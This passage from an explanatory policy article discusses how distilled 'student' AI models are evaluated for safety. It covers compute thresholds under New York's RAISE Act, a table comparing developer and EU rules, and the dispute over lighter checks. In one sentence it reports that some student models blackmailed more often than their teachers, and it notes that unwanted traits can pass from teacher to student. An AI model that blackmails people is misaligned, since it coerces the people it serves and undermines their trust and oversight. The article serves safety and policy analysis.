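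The original rule would probably have missed this student too. Even at $10 per million tokens, the teacher's 10 billion tokens would cost $100,000, and fine-tuning would cost much less. Removing that rule matters more for large distilled models. If a processor costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The original rule would therefore have covered distilled models that took between 3.6 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, which are no longer covered.

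The Act treats a distilled model above 10²⁶ operations like any other frontier model. A large developer that releases such a model, or a substantially modified version of one, must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. The developer sets out in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The Act does not specify which tests to run or whether a teacher model's results can substitute for a student's.

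The Act could still lead a developer to examine the teacher. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their frontier models internally, and send the state a summary every three months or on another agreed schedule. Generating training data is an internal use. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most of the traits researchers have seen pass from teacher to student would be hard to connect to harm on that scale. According to Cooley, New York took its definitions of frontier model and catastrophic risk almost directly from California's law, which has been in force since January 2026, so the same limits apply in New York.

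The table compares the main provisions.

| Document | What the developer must test | Whether the teacher's evaluation may stand in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Frontier models before release; distilled models only after an unexpected and significant increase in capability | Ordinarily yes, if the teacher was below the High threshold |
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | All publicly deployed models, in a report every three to six months | Partly, if Anthropic can justify analyzing the two models together |
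| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Models with systemic risk, before release | Partly; it can replace outside evaluators but not the provider's own tests |
| New York's RAISE Act (as amended in March 2026) | No prescribed tests; large developers summarize their own risk assessments for models above 10²⁶ operations | No rule |
| Google Cloud's distillation service | Recommended quality comparisons, with no safety test | No rule |

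### The dispute over lighter checks

Developers can reasonably argue that evaluating each distilled model separately would take too long. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of a systemic risk, and they list four risks that every provider must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If those rules applied to a family of six distilled models like DeepSeek's, separate evaluations would take one team 480 business days, or nearly two years. The same evaluators could spend that time on the next frontier model, where a mistake would probably be more serious.

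The number of models is also growing. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. Anthropic recommends that rules spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

Limited capability protects against some harms. A student model that can't plan a cyberattack won't carry one out, whatever its tendencies. A student is also unlikely to gain dangerous knowledge from the text of a teacher that lacks it. But the student may already have that knowledge from its own pretraining, so this argument works best when the developer has also tested the student's base model.

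Critics can reply that a model's capability limits how bad a single failure can be, but not how often failures happen. Some student models blackmailed more often than their teachers. Cloud and colleagues concluded from their own experiments that safety evaluations need to go deeper than a model's behavior. Small models also handle many requests, and Google Cloud recommends distillation for "high-volume" applications. A model that handles ten million requests a day and fails on one in a thousand fails 10,000 times a day.

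The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the tests that take the most work are often not the most relevant ones. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon may take experts and weeks of work, while many tests of a model's tendencies are automated and need only a few hundred or a few thousand prompts. A rule could therefore exempt a weaker student from the capability tests its teacher had passed and still require behavioral tests of the student. Companies already accept more overhead than this for safety in other areas. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%.

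Such a rule would work for a distilled model, because the developer can test the exact model it will release, but less well for a public dataset, whose publisher can't know which models others will train on it. The publisher could instead report results for a test student and its control, using one named base model and training recipe, along with the teacher's version and the generation prompts. Users with a different base model would still have to run their own tests, but they would know what had already been tried.
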